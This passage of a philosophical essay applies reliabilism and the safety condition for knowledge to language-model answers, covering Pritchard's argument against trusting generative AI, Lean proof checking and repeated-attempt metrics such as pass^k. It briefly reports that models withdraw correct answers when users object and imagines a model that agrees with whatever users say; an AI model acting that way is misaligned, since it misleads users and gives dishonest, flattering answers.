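Laurence BonJour's objection would remain even if someone solved the generality problem. He imagined a man called Norman with perfectly reliable clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence about whether such powers exist or whether he has one. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief is true and comes from his clairvoyance, but it seems unreasonable for him to hold it. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, counts this among the three most important problems for Goldman, because it suggests that a reliable process is not sufficient for justification.

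A model that answers from training alone resembles Norman in some ways. It can give "14 March" as Einstein's birthday without any record of which texts the date came from or how often its answers of this kind are right. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models come close to reliabilist justification but can't justify their answers by reflecting on reasons. According to Hila, only reflective justification produces knowledge, and models pass on information that people have already justified in this way.

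Goldman had already added a condition that deals with some cases like Norman's. He described a man, Jones, whose parents falsely tell him that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that year are almost all wrong. Jones has every reason to trust his parents but goes on believing the memories. The memories are genuine and reliable, yet he doesn't seem justified in believing them. Goldman therefore also required that the believer have no other reliable process available that would have led them to give up the belief. Jones could have used such a process by thinking through what his parents told him. In 1986 Goldman gave a similar reply about Norman, arguing that he ought to have reasoned that he would have noticed some sign of a clairvoyant power if he had one.

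The added condition applies to people who use chatbots. Someone who has read that a model often invents birthdays, and still believes one without checking, is ignoring a reason to doubt it. The condition can also apply to the model itself. If it would withdraw "9 May" when asked to review its evidence, and such reviews usually remove false answers but keep true ones, then an available process would have prevented the answer. The reviews have to keep true answers because models also abandon correct answers when a user disagrees. Goldman did not want to count every possible search for new evidence as an available process, so failing to search the web would not by itself make an answer unjustified.

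He also refused to require that believers have views about their own reliability, since young children and animals don't. This makes it less clear that Norman's case counts against models. If models are more like children than like reflective adults, a reliable process may be enough for them to have knowledge. But unlike young children, models can discuss their own track records when asked.

### Justified though unreliable

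Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen raise the opposite objection. In their example, someone has experiences exactly like yours and reasons as carefully as you do, but a demon makes all of those experiences misleading. The victim's beliefs are nearly all false, yet they seem as well justified as yours. If they are, justification doesn't require a reliable process.

A reliabilist's verdict on the demon's victim depends on where they measure reliability. They can measure it in the demon's world and accept that the victim's beliefs are unjustified. Lyons lists other places reliabilists have proposed measuring it, including the actual world, "normal" worlds and the environment for which the process was designed. By any of these standards, the victim's methods can still count as reliable. Goldman considered a similar move for a world in which a friendly demon makes wishes come true. Wishful thinking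 would be reliable there, but people might still call it unjustified because they judge it by how it works in the actual world.

Something like the demon's world is easy to build for a model. Suppose two copies of the same model answer questions by searching the web, but somebody has connected one of them to a fake web where nearly all the birthdays are wrong. Both copies read and summarise pages equally well. The deceived copy is unreliable about birthdays in the environment where it operates, but reliable in the one its developers designed it for. Most of its answers about birthdays are false and so can't be knowledge on any account, which means the choice of environment matters only for the few dates that the forger forgot to change. Even if those answers are justified, the copy was lucky to find them, so there is still a strong case that they aren't knowledge.

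### Crediting the believer's competence

Virtue reliabilists try to answer both objections by looking at the believer's abilities. Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A skilful shot may hit the target only because one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. The shot is accurate and skilful, but it isn't accurate because it is skilful. For Sosa, a person knows something when their belief is true because of their competence. John Greco holds that a person who knows something deserves credit for getting the truth.

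This allows the demon's victim to be competent but in the wrong surroundings, like a good archer in a storm. Norman's case is harder. Greco requires that an ability be a stable part of the person's character and work together with their other abilities. If Norman's clairvoyance operates in isolation, so that nothing else he learns could correct it, his true belief isn't to his credit in the right way. But if it were well integrated with everything else he knows, it would be hard to deny that he knows, and BonJour's case would be much less convincing.

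Weller's birthday resembles the shot with two gusts. The editors' mistake would have made the answer wrong, but the two months happened to be the same. Sosa can say that "March" was competently produced but isn't knowledge, whereas Goldman has to add a separate condition to get that result. A correct answer about Einstein, by contrast, is right because of the model's ability, if training has given it an ability to retain dates that many texts agree on.

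However, a competence can be described as broadly or narrowly as a process. An archer may be excellent at 20 yards and poor at 80, and a model can be good at dates in general but bad at composers' birthdays. A model's users pose a further problem. Jennifer Lackey describes a visitor to Chicago who comes to know the way by asking a passer-by. Most of the credit for the visitor's true belief seems to belong to the passer-by. If so, credit can't be what makes that belief knowledge, and the same applies to someone who learns a date from a chatbot.

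### Reliabilism about computers

Philosophers of science faced a version of these questions before language models became common, because scientists rely on computer simulations that nobody can check step by step. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, even if no human could follow the calculation. They call this view computational reliabilism. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to algorithms in general, as an alternative to justifying their outputs by revealing how they work inside.

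Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek ask researchers to give reasons for thinking the process is reliable. They describe four sources of such reasons. Researchers can verify that the program correctly carries out the mathematics and validate its results against observation. They can check whether differently built models give the same result (robustness analysis). They can also examine the record of similar programs and consult experts. These sources differ in strength, and Durán and Formanek regard expert opinion by itself as rather weak.

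Testing a language model on questions with known answers is a kind of validation, but verification is much harder to apply. A climate simulation is supposed to solve known equations, whereas no equation gives a composer's date of birth. Agreement between models is useful only if they differ enough that a shared result isn't an artefact of how they were built. Two language models that learned from the same mistaken web page, for example, can agree on the wrong date.

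Paul Humphreys argued that a high truth ratio isn't enough, because a single terrible error can destroy an algorithm's claim to be reliable. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, illustrates this with a face-recognition program that almost always identifies the right suspect but then picks out an innocent person. He also cites the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Engineers had reused software from Ariane 4, where it worked, without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path. The new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the number format the software used to store it.

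Durán replies that such errors happen when a reason for trusting the algorithm was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and sets out conditions for suspending or revising that trust. This seems right about Ariane. The software's good record came from one kind of flight, and the failure showed that the record didn't apply to another. Similarly, an outrageous error by a language model barely changes the overall truth ratio, but it may reveal a type of question on which the ratio is very low.

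In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) questions whether the theory can justify reliance on machine learning. Drawing partly on his work, Schmidt and Blatt argue that people need at least some information about a system's inner workings to tell what sort of errors to expect. They also think Durán and Formanek measure the wrong process. When a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a new operator may take it as certain while an experienced one remains cautious. The process that produces the operator's belief includes the operator, so it can be reliable for one person and not for another. In the invented table, 90% of a user's beliefs are true if they believe all the model's answers, and 98% are true if they believe only its high-confidence answers, though they form fewer beliefs overall. Since most users can't investigate a system themselves, Schmidt and Blatt want independent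 certifiers to test systems together with the people who will use them.

### What a benchmark score can establish about one answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly on a benchmark of 1,000. If a user's question is like those in the test, and the user has no other evidence about the answer, 90% is a good estimate of the chance that the answer is right. The margin of error from the limited number of questions is only about two percentage points either way.

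Once the user notices that the question is about a minor composer's birthday, the model's overall benchmark score is no longer the best guide. But if the benchmark has only 20 questions of that kind and the model gets 12 right, the margin of error around 60% is more than 20 points either way. Narrower types of question fit the case more closely but usually have fewer test results.

Even an exact benchmark score doesn't show how a model reached its correct answers. Suppose one model has reliably retained the answers to 80% of a set of true-or-false questions and guesses the rest, getting half of its guesses right. It scores 90%, and one in nine of its correct answers is a lucky guess. Another model recalls an answer to every question by a single process that is wrong 10% of the time. It also scores 90%, but none of its correct answers is a guess. The second model's errors count against its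 correct answers if 90% is below the reliability required for knowledge. The first model's wrong guesses count against its right guesses but not against the answers it retained.

For the same reason, a low score doesn't show that a model knows nothing. A model that reliably retained only a tenth of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 55%, and on Goldman's theory the retained answers could still be as well justified as anyone's.

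## Safety: whether the answer could easily have been wrong

A truth ratio describes a whole class of answers. Many epistemologists think that knowing also depends on the individual belief, particularly on whether it would have been wrong if things had been slightly different. If two people cross a frozen lake and arrive dry, but one of them walked on ice that was about to crack, only the other crossed safely.

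Philosophers describe "slightly different" in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A world is close if it resembles the actual one in the ways that matter to the belief. For example, a world in which you caught a later bus is close, while one in which a demon feeds you false experiences is distant.

### Sensitivity, and a fact that changed after training

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that someone knows a proposition by a given method only if they would not have believed it by that method had it been false. This is the sensitivity condition. A person meets it if they do not believe the proposition in the closest possible world where it is false. Dharmottara's thirsty travellers fail it, because the mirage would have convinced them there was water even if there had been none under the rock.

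Suppose a model's training texts end in June, when Maria Ortega is the mayor of a small town. In September a user asks who the mayor is, and the model correctly answers "Maria Ortega" without searching the web. Ortega resigns in October. Another user asks in November and gets the same answer, which is now false.

The answer already had the same weakness in September, because nothing after June could affect it. If Ortega had no longer been mayor in September, it would probably have been because she resigned over the summer, and the model would still have named her. The September answer was therefore true but insensitive. A model that checked the town's website would do better, provided someone kept the site up to date. Einstein's birthday doesn't raise this problem, because if he had been born on 15 March, the training texts would give that date.

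Sensitivity may be too strict a requirement, though. Someone who spent the summer on a remote island would also name Ortega in September, and many people would say they know who the mayor is. A more general objection is that, on Nozick's condition, George knows that he has hands but doesn't know that he isn't the handless victim of a demon. If he had lost his hands he would have noticed, so his belief that he has them is sensitive. But if a demon were deceiving a handless George, he would still believe that no demon was deceiving him, so that belief is not sensitive. This combination sounds absurd, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it is the main reason most epistemologists now reject the condition.

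### Turning the condition round

In 1999 Ernest Sosa suggested replacing sensitivity with safety:

Sensitivity: if the proposition were false, the person would not believe it.

Safety: if the person were to believe the proposition, it would be true.

These are not equivalent, though they look it, because statements about what would have happened can't always be reversed in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives an example from David Lewis. Suppose Boris stayed away from a party to avoid Olga, who was keen to see him. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. The reverse, that if Olga had stayed at home Boris would have too, is false, because he would have taken the chance to go.

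A belief is safe if it is true in the close worlds where the person holds it. If no close world contains a deceiving demon, George's belief that he isn't a demon's victim is safe, although it is insensitive. The September answer about Ortega may also be safe if mayors of that town seldom leave office early, but it was not safe if she wrote a resignation letter in August and then tore it up.

A belief can also be sensitive without being safe. In a case from Goldman, Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer that happens to give the right reading, 38°C. In the closest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief is sensitive. But in other close worlds she reads the thermometer and forms a false belief about her temperature.

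In Timothy Williamson's account of safety, published in 2000, someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. He allows no error in any close possible world, but he thinks that judging which cases are similar enough partly depends on judging whether the person knows. He means the condition to describe the structure of knowledge, not to test for it. Pritchard offers a test, which grew out of his 2005 account of luck. In that account, an event is lucky if it happens but fails to happen in many close worlds that start from the same conditions. A soldier is luckier if a sniper misses him by a centimetre than by a metre. For Pritchard, a belief is safe if it stays true in most of the close worlds where the person forms it in the same way, and in all of the closest ones. He calls the luck that this excludes veritic luck.

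None of these versions requires the person to form the belief in every close world. Someone who sees a car coming can know it is coming, even if they might easily have been watching a squirrel instead. Similarly, a model's answer can be safe even if the model might easily have declined to answer.

### The lottery ticket

Suppose you hold one of ten million tickets in a lottery. The draw has taken place, and though you haven't heard the result, you believe from the odds alone that your ticket lost. You would still be appalled if a friend tore it up for that reason. The ticket did lose, and your belief had a 99.99999% chance of being true, but most epistemologists would say you didn't know it. Pritchard (2026) explains in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that you would have been wrong if a few coloured balls had fallen slightly differently.

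You can come to know that you lost a lottery by reading the result in a respected newspaper. The chance of a misprint may well be greater than one in ten million, so this belief could be more likely to be false than one based only on ten-million-to-one odds, which doesn't count as knowledge. Pritchard attributes the difference to the great care newspapers take over lottery results, which means a misprint could not easily happen.

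*No Safe Haven for the Virtuous* gives a reason that relies less on intuition. If you could know from the odds that your ticket lost, you could know the same about every other losing ticket, since nothing distinguishes yours. You could then combine this knowledge to work out which ticket won, but nobody can learn that from the odds.

Sosa has come to disagree. He imagines a company with a million telephone operators, one of whom lies. A caller could just as easily have reached the liar as any other operator, yet it seems that the caller can learn something from an honest one. Sosa concludes that you can know your ticket lost, too. *No Safe Haven for the Virtuous* replies that the caller believes what someone has told them and doesn't calculate odds. If the caller believed the operator only because of the odds, they would no longer seem to know.

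Most people who read a chatbot's answer "14 March" simply accept it, like Sosa's caller. Someone who accepts it because the model gets 99.9% of such questions right is reasoning like the ticket holder. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) draws the same comparison for machine learning in general, and argues that we shouldn't trust a system's outputs if believing them is like believing something on statistics alone.

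Not every possible error is a close one. Otherwise nobody would know anything about the future, because any prediction has some chance of being false. Yet people say they know that sixty golfers won't all score a hole-in-one on the same hole. Williamson therefore separates safety from low probability. If a hundred snipers each have a small chance of hitting you, your overall risk may be large, but if you are safe from each of them, you are safe from them all. This seems to fit the ordinary meaning of "safe", but it gives no formula for deciding when an improbable error is close.

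### Facts that could not easily have been different

Surprisingly, the safety condition as Sosa first stated it counts some lucky guesses as safe. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 had guessed Adam Kalai's birthday correctly on a fourth attempt, and a user had believed it. Kalai was born decades ago, so his birthday is the same in every close world, and the user is right in every close world where they believe that date.

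Philosophers noticed this problem in mathematics, where true propositions are true in every possible world. In an example from *Global Safety*, Paige types 12 × 13 into a calculator that, unknown to her, produces answers at random. It happens to show 156, the correct answer. Her belief could not have been false, but she doesn't know the answer. The problem also arises outside mathematics. *Global Safety* describes Fred, who is colour-blind and believes that a frog in front of him is green. Every frog in the region is bound to be green, so his belief is true in all nearby worlds, although he can't tell green from red.

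The usual fix is to consider the other beliefs that the same method could easily have produced. Paige, for example, could easily have believed that 12 × 13 = 146. Pritchard now counts every belief formed on the same basis, and Williamson counts beliefs in "close" propositions formed on a close basis, though he doesn't define closeness. *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* proposes a more definite condition, that a belief is safe if the person could not easily have believed a false answer to the same question. The lucky guess about Kalai is unsafe by this condition because other attempts gave other dates.

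Someone might pick a number at random, happen to pick a prime, and check it on a calculator that calls every number prime. They could not easily have got a false answer to the question "Is this number prime?", so safety on that question alone doesn't explain why they don't know the answer. *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* suggests looking at a wider question, such as "Which numbers are prime?" A model that agreed with whatever its user said would be like this calculator, because it would confirm false statements as readily as true ones.

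With this repair, the randomness in a model's output also matters. If a model gives 14 March a probability of 98% as Einstein's birthday, about one run in fifty will produce something else, even with no change to the facts about Einstein or to the training. Developers can remove this risk by having the program always choose the most probable token, but that wouldn't turn a guess into knowledge. A model with no useful information about Kalai's birthday would repeat one date every time, and slightly different training texts might have made it repeat another.

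### Pritchard's argument that trusting a model is not a route to knowledge

In August 2026 Pritchard used the safety condition to argue that nobody gains knowledge by trusting generative AI. The argument has four steps:

1. Trusting something involves relying on it for an outcome, and such reliance is appropriate only if the outcome is safe.
2. A belief is knowledge only if it is safe.
3. Models' answers are mostly accurate, but they are unsafe, because models are indifferent to truth.
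4. So models are untrustworthy sources, and someone whose only basis for a belief is that a model said so does not know it.

Pritchard also argues that models can't deserve the kind of trust we place in people, because that trust requires an informant who believes what they say. The argument from safety doesn't depend on this claim. It applies to models as devices, which people can trust in the way they trust a parachute or a car.

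The parachute example supports step 1. A parachute might open 99% of the time but have a design flaw that makes it nearly fail whenever someone pulls the cord. It would be reliable, but no sensible person would trust it. Pritchard thinks this is why skydivers carry a second parachute. The main one seldom fails, but a skydiver with two could not easily end up with neither open.

Even if step 1 is true, models may not be like the flawed parachute. A 99% success rate could also come from a batch in which one parachute in a hundred has a torn canopy and the rest are perfect. Similarly, a model can guess some answers and reliably retain the others. To establish step 3 for every answer, Pritchard has to show that even the answer about Einstein could easily have been wrong.

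Pritchard's evidence begins with hallucinations, including invented sources, which models usually withdraw as soon as a user objects. He infers that the model was neither confused, like an expert who makes an honest mistake, nor lying, since a liar would probably stick to the story. He calls this "epistemic indifference", a term he takes from Johan Fredrikzon. Models also withdraw correct answers when users object, which makes the charge of indifference more plausible but doesn't show how easily the original answer could have been wrong.

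Pritchard's other evidence concerns images. A model may describe one picture accurately and then give a wildly wrong description of another that looks identical to a person, because a few pixels differ. This is closer to the evidence he needs, since safety concerns small differences such as a tiny change in the input. How easily the model could have been wrong still depends on how often such pictures turn up. If people find them only by searching, the model may be unlikely to misdescribe an ordinary photograph. The equivalent for factual questions would be a slight rewording that changes the answer, and researchers can test for that.

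Pritchard argues that a model's answers are unsafe because the model is indifferent to truth. In his view, it gives true answers by default because it has learned to imitate experts, but its indifference means it will also easily produce false ones in surprising places. This doesn't follow from indifference alone, since a process with no aim, like a thermometer's, can still track the truth closely. Indifference may explain why a model's errors are hard to foresee, but whether the model could easily have made a particular error depends on the process that produced its answer.

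### How far one error reaches

DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers about Kalai count against its answer about Einstein being knowledge only if both came from the same method. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Pat, who draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. One card says that oranges are fruits, and the next says that America is a province of Australia. Pat doesn't know that oranges are fruits, at least not from the card, because the same method could easily have led to a false belief. If "believing what this model says" is a single method, then users don't know its correct answers from the model either, for the same reason.

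That description seems too broad, but any other raises the generality problem. Williamson acknowledges the problem and distinguishes methods very finely. He thinks that judging whether a woman is married by looking at her ring is one method if she always wears it and a different method if she doesn't. By the same standard, relying on the model about Einstein is a different method from relying on it about Kalai, because the training texts make the answer about Einstein dependable but leave the one about Kalai to chance.

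However, defining methods very narrowly makes safety too easy to achieve. *Global Safety* adapts Goldman's thermometer case to show this. Tom has a box of thermometers, only one of which works, and he happens to pick it. If his method is "using this working thermometer", his belief about his temperature is safe, but he surely doesn't know his temperature, since he could easily have picked a broken one. The paper proposes that the person's inquiry determines which other beliefs count toward safety. In another case, Sofia looks at a bowl in which the apples are real and all the other fruits are plastic. She correctly identifies an apple, but she could easily have pointed to a plastic banana and believed it was real.

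This means that a chatbot's answer can be safe for one user and not for another. Someone who wants to know Einstein's birthday could not easily have asked about Kalai's instead. Someone who asks for the birthdays of 500 scientists, many of them obscure, and accepts the whole list could easily have picked up a false belief in the same inquiry. Like Tom with his box, the second user cannot tell the good entries from the bad ones, so only the first knows when Einstein was born, even though both read the same words.

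Bernecker (2020), in *Against global method safety*, thinks it is too restrictive to count errors about similar propositions at all. Some methods can produce only one belief, so there are no similar ones to check. He also discusses cases in which a precise belief is unsafe but a similar, less precise one would be true in more circumstances. A model might easily get the day of a composer's birth wrong but be unlikely to get the century wrong. It would be strange if the risk of error about the day prevented a user from knowing the century.

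Pritchard could reply that users can't tell which subjects a model is dependable on, and that hallucinations turn up where nobody expects them. This reply is good for obscure subjects and for users who accept every answer, but weaker for facts that thousands of texts repeat. Errors about those facts are rare enough that it would take specific evidence to show that the model could easily have been wrong.

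### Newspapers, experts and better models

Newspapers print mistakes and doctors misread scans, so a standard that excludes every fallible source would leave us with very little knowledge. Pritchard doesn't want such a standard. He distinguishes fallibility from fragility, and says that experts who make mistakes are at least trying to give accurate information. Experts do differ from models in this way, but trying to be accurate doesn't make an answer safe. A conscientious doctor who can't make out a blurred scan could still easily be wrong.

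He could give a better reply by pointing to the checks that surround newspapers and experts. An editor compares the printed lottery numbers with the official ones, so a misprint reaches readers only if both the typesetter and the editor miss it. If a model answers from training alone, no comparable check can catch an unlucky sample before it reaches the user. This argument is stronger than one based on motives, but it applies only to models without adequate checks, not to generative AI as such. Some systems now search for sources and review their drafts before answering.

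The argument also makes an empirical claim that could become outdated. Pritchard's examples come from research published between 2019 and 2025, and hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. He can reply that a lower error rate is not enough, because adding another ten million tickets to the lottery makes your belief that you hold a losing ticket more likely to be true without making it knowledge.

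Whether this reply works depends on why the error rate fell. Suppose a main parachute fails once in a hundred jumps and so does the reserve. If the failures are independent, both will fail about once in 10,000 jumps, and a single flaw is no longer enough to kill anyone. But if both have the same faulty cord, the reserve adds almost no protection. Similarly, a model that checks its answer against a birth register has an additional safeguard, whereas one that just guesses wrong less often may still give answers that could easily have been wrong. Pritchard accepts that developers might one day remove the sources of unsafety, in which case AI could become trustworthy as a device. His conclusion therefore applies to current models and needs rechecking whenever they change.

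### Whether reliability brings safety, and whether knowledge needs it

Pritchard treats reliability as just the proportion of successful outcomes. Palermos (2013), in *Could Reliability Naturally imply Safety?*, argues that cognitive abilities are safe as well as reliable, so someone who reaches the truth through ability doesn't have to meet a separate safety condition. He supports this with an evolutionary explanation of why reliability implies safety. If something similar held for language models, a model with a real ability to recall well-documented dates would also recall them safely.

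Pritchard mentions this view in a note and is sceptical of it. *No Safe Haven for the Virtuous* gives a reason to doubt related attempts to derive safety from ability. In its example, someone drops a rubbish bag down a damaged chute and believes that it will soon be in the basement. The bag will get there only if she drops it exactly as she usually does, and she does. Her belief is true in the closest worlds but false in most other nearby ones, because the slightest change would leave the bag stuck. A model's success could be just as precarious if it answered correctly only when users phrased the question in the most common form. Safety might still follow from ability if having an ability includes coping with small changes, but then a good score on a fixed test doesn't establish that the model has the ability.

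Other philosophers reject step 2 of Pritchard's argument. In a case from Juan Comesaña, Judy gives guests accurate directions to a Halloween party. The host plans to move the party if Michael turns up, so that Michael won't find it. One guest nearly came in a realistic Michael costume. This guest seems to know where the party is from Judy's directions, even though the belief could easily have been false. *Yes, Safety is in Danger* (Bogardus and Marxen, 2013) defends a similar counterexample that Bogardus had proposed earlier, in which someone reads the time from an extremely reliable clock that could easily have been malfunctioning at that moment.

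In a chatbot version of this case, a company testing a faulty update to its model comes within minutes of releasing it by accident. That evening, a user asks for Einstein's birthday and gets the right answer from the old model. If the old model was a good enough source the day before, it is hard to believe that a near miss the user never heard about could stop the user from knowing the answer.

Pritchard replies to the clock case that we should hold fixed the basis the person actually had, a working clock, and ignore worlds in which the clock was faulty. This is a sensible way to defend the safety condition, but it makes step 3 harder to defend. If the clock's good condition is part of the basis, then the model's good condition on a well-documented subject seems to be part of the basis too, and the user's belief about Einstein is safe. If Pritchard describes the basis more broadly, as "the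 model's answer", he can keep step 3, but then he needs a reason not to describe the basis in the clock case as "the clock's reading". One possible reason is that a model's errors come from its normal operation, whereas the clock's would come from a breakdown.

Vandenburgh, in *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, responds to such problems by replacing ordinary safety with a condition on how evidence is connected to facts. Piller (2019), in *Beware of Safety*, argues that people want to be safe from error themselves, which means being able to get the right answer, whatever it turns out to be, and that whether a belief is safely true doesn't matter to anyone. In the case of Kalai's birthday, people would benefit from a model that would have given the right date whichever day he was born on, but not from one whose single lucky guess remained true in every close world.

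### Checked answers and machine-checked proofs

Pritchard's conclusion covers only people who accept a model's answer without checking it. Someone who expects hallucinations, checks the answer and finds independent support for it can have a safe belief, and so gain knowledge with the model's help. Asking the same model to confirm its answer usually doesn't provide independent support, since whatever caused an error may also cause the model to confirm it. Judging the answer by its style doesn't help much either. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new difficulty.

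Mathematics has an unusually good way of checking answers. In the programming language Lean, people and AI systems can write proofs explicitly enough for a small program, called the kernel, to check every step against fixed logical rules. Suppose a mathematician asks a model for a Lean proof of a new theorem, and the kernel rejects 199 attempts before accepting one. The model was wrong far more often than it was right, but the mathematician's method is to believe only what the kernel accepts. A false statement could not easily pass that check.

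The repaired safety condition is essential here because a true theorem is true in every possible world. On Sosa's original definition, even someone who believed the theorem because of a coin toss would have a safe belief. The repaired condition rules this out because the coin toss could just as easily have led to a false belief. A persuasive proof in ordinary English could also have led to a false belief if the mathematician accepted whatever the model wrote.

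A Lean proof establishes only the statement as written in Lean, which may not mean what the mathematician intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so "3 − 5 = 0" is a theorem. If the model translates her conjecture into Lean and she doesn't read the translation, she may have a valid proof of a different statement. Her belief in the conjecture would then still depend on trusting the model. There is also a slight chance that Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, has a bug that lets false statements through, but many people rely on the kernel and such a bug would be serious and conspicuous.

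Few factual questions come with anything like a kernel that can check the answer. For Kalai's birthday, the nearest equivalent would be an official record or Kalai himself. In *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models*, DuVall (2026) concludes that models can be credible as experts in limited circumstances, but not as ordinary testifiers. Trust in limited circumstances fits the cases here better than a complete ban. If we describe methods finely enough to allow knowledge from clocks and newspapers, a user who asks only about Einstein's birthday can probably gain knowledge by trusting a dependable model's answer, but a user who accepts a correct guess about Kalai's birthday cannot.

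Someone other than the user can also do the checking. Suppose a company connects its model to Lean, has someone confirm that each formal statement matches the question, and shows users only the theorems that pass. A user who trusts this service without checking anything has a safe belief, even though the model still makes 199 mistakes for every success.

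## Testing stability by repeating and rewording questions

A belief is safe if the same method could not easily have led to a false one. With people, philosophers usually have to imagine what would have happened in similar cases, because nobody can ask a witness the same question a hundred times and erase the witness's memory after each answer. Researchers can do almost the same thing with a language model by starting a new conversation each time. They can also reword the question or change a detail in it. Suppose a model gives the correct date when a user asks for Einstein's birthday. The user could easily have typed "When was Einstein born?" instead, and if the model would then have given a different date, its first answer was right partly by luck.

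Each repeat has to be asked in a new conversation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the usual formulas assume that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. Asking again in the same conversation breaks this assumption, because the model's first answer is part of the text it continues. If the model reasons in writing, it should also produce new reasoning for each repeat, because Smolin and Wilder found that a model's estimates depend heavily on the reasoning that precedes them.

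### Right once or right every time

Pass@1 is the share of questions a model gets right on a single attempt, which is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is right, averaged over the questions. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts are right. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests models as customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because these agents have to succeed every time.

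Pass@k, which counts a success if any of k answers is right, is useful when there is a way to identify the right one. A mathematician who can check proofs with the Lean kernel needs only one valid proof in 200 attempts. But someone who gets three different birthdays for Adam Kalai and can't check them is hardly better off if one is right. For answers that users accept without checking, pass^k, which counts a success only if all k answers are right, is closer to what safety requires.

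Researchers usually make more than k attempts. If they make n attempts and c of them are right, the standard estimates for a question are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose a model gets a question right five times out of six. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts, and five of them leave out the wrong one. Pass^4 is therefore one third, even though pass@1 is 83% and pass@4 is 100%.

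*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early τ-bench result in which OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt (pass@1), but on only 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only about 2% of tasks (0.61⁸ ≈ 0.02). Since the actual figure was 25%, it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

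*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves a general version of this. If some hidden factor makes all attempts at a task easier or harder, pass^k is at least as high as pass@1 raised to the power k. In the extreme case, where a model always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the rest, both pass@1 and pass^8 are 50%, whereas independent errors would give a pass^8 of 0.4%. A pass^k far above the figure for independent errors therefore suggests that errors are concentrated in certain tasks.

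### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published a test of this kind made of questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 text and image prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three variants, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic.

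Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures that would look absurd in a capable model. The results therefore don't estimate how often models fail at easy questions in general, where errors are probably rarer. They also excluded every question that all five older models got right each time, so the test can't show whether newer models have started failing at those.

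Kelly and colleagues then tested 18 models. The best five had a pass@1 of 96% to 98%, but on a stricter measure called family pass^4 they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. If the 4 meant four answers, independent errors at 97% accuracy would give 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885, slightly above that average, and the models' errors would seem to fall more or less at random.

But Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model earns credit for a family only if all 16 of its answers are right, from four attempts at each of the four prompts. If errors were independent, the score would be 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61, far below 85.8%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single attempts, which would predict a score of about 70% if its errors were independent, but it scored 92.4%. The models' errors were therefore concentrated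 in some families.

### Why it matters where the errors fall

Two models can both answer 97% of questions correctly but differ in how stable their answers are. One has a 3% chance of error on every attempt at every question. The other always gets the same three questions out of 100 wrong. If a question counts as correct only when all 16 attempts at it are right, the first model would score about 61% and the second 97%.

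If the errors are scattered, the safety of every correct answer is in doubt, because the model could have answered the same question falsely on the next draw. If the errors are concentrated, the model mishandles three questions, but its answers to the other 97 never vary. Those answers could still be unsafe for reasons other than the random draw.

The top five models on Humanity's First Exam seem closer to the second pattern. Their average results are consistent with answering about six families in seven almost perfectly and getting about a fifth of the answers wrong in the rest, though other patterns would fit too. The wrong answers were also mostly of one kind. Across the models tested, 73% came from misperceiving an image, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. These errors are therefore weak evidence against a model's answer about Einstein's birthday.

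The same model can succeed inconsistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, gave models three attempts at each task. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% but all three times on only 31%. On another group of 18, it failed every attempt at every task. A user who saw only an overall score could not tell the two kinds of task apart. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates them by counting successes on each task and identifying the tasks that a model completes on every run.

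Versions of the safety condition differ on how much scattered error is compatible with knowledge. Williamson allows no error in any close case, and a case that differs only in the random draw seems as close as any. An unlucky draw is like a few lottery balls falling differently. On Williamson's version, even a 1% chance of error on each draw might stop a right answer from being knowledge.

That seems too demanding, because people make occasional slips too. Faisal reports that the human raters for Humanity's First Exam averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. Few people would conclude from such slips that someone who correctly counts four mugs doesn't know there are four. Pritchard's version allows some error, but not in the closest cases, and it doesn't settle whether a rare draw is one of those.

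### Changing the question

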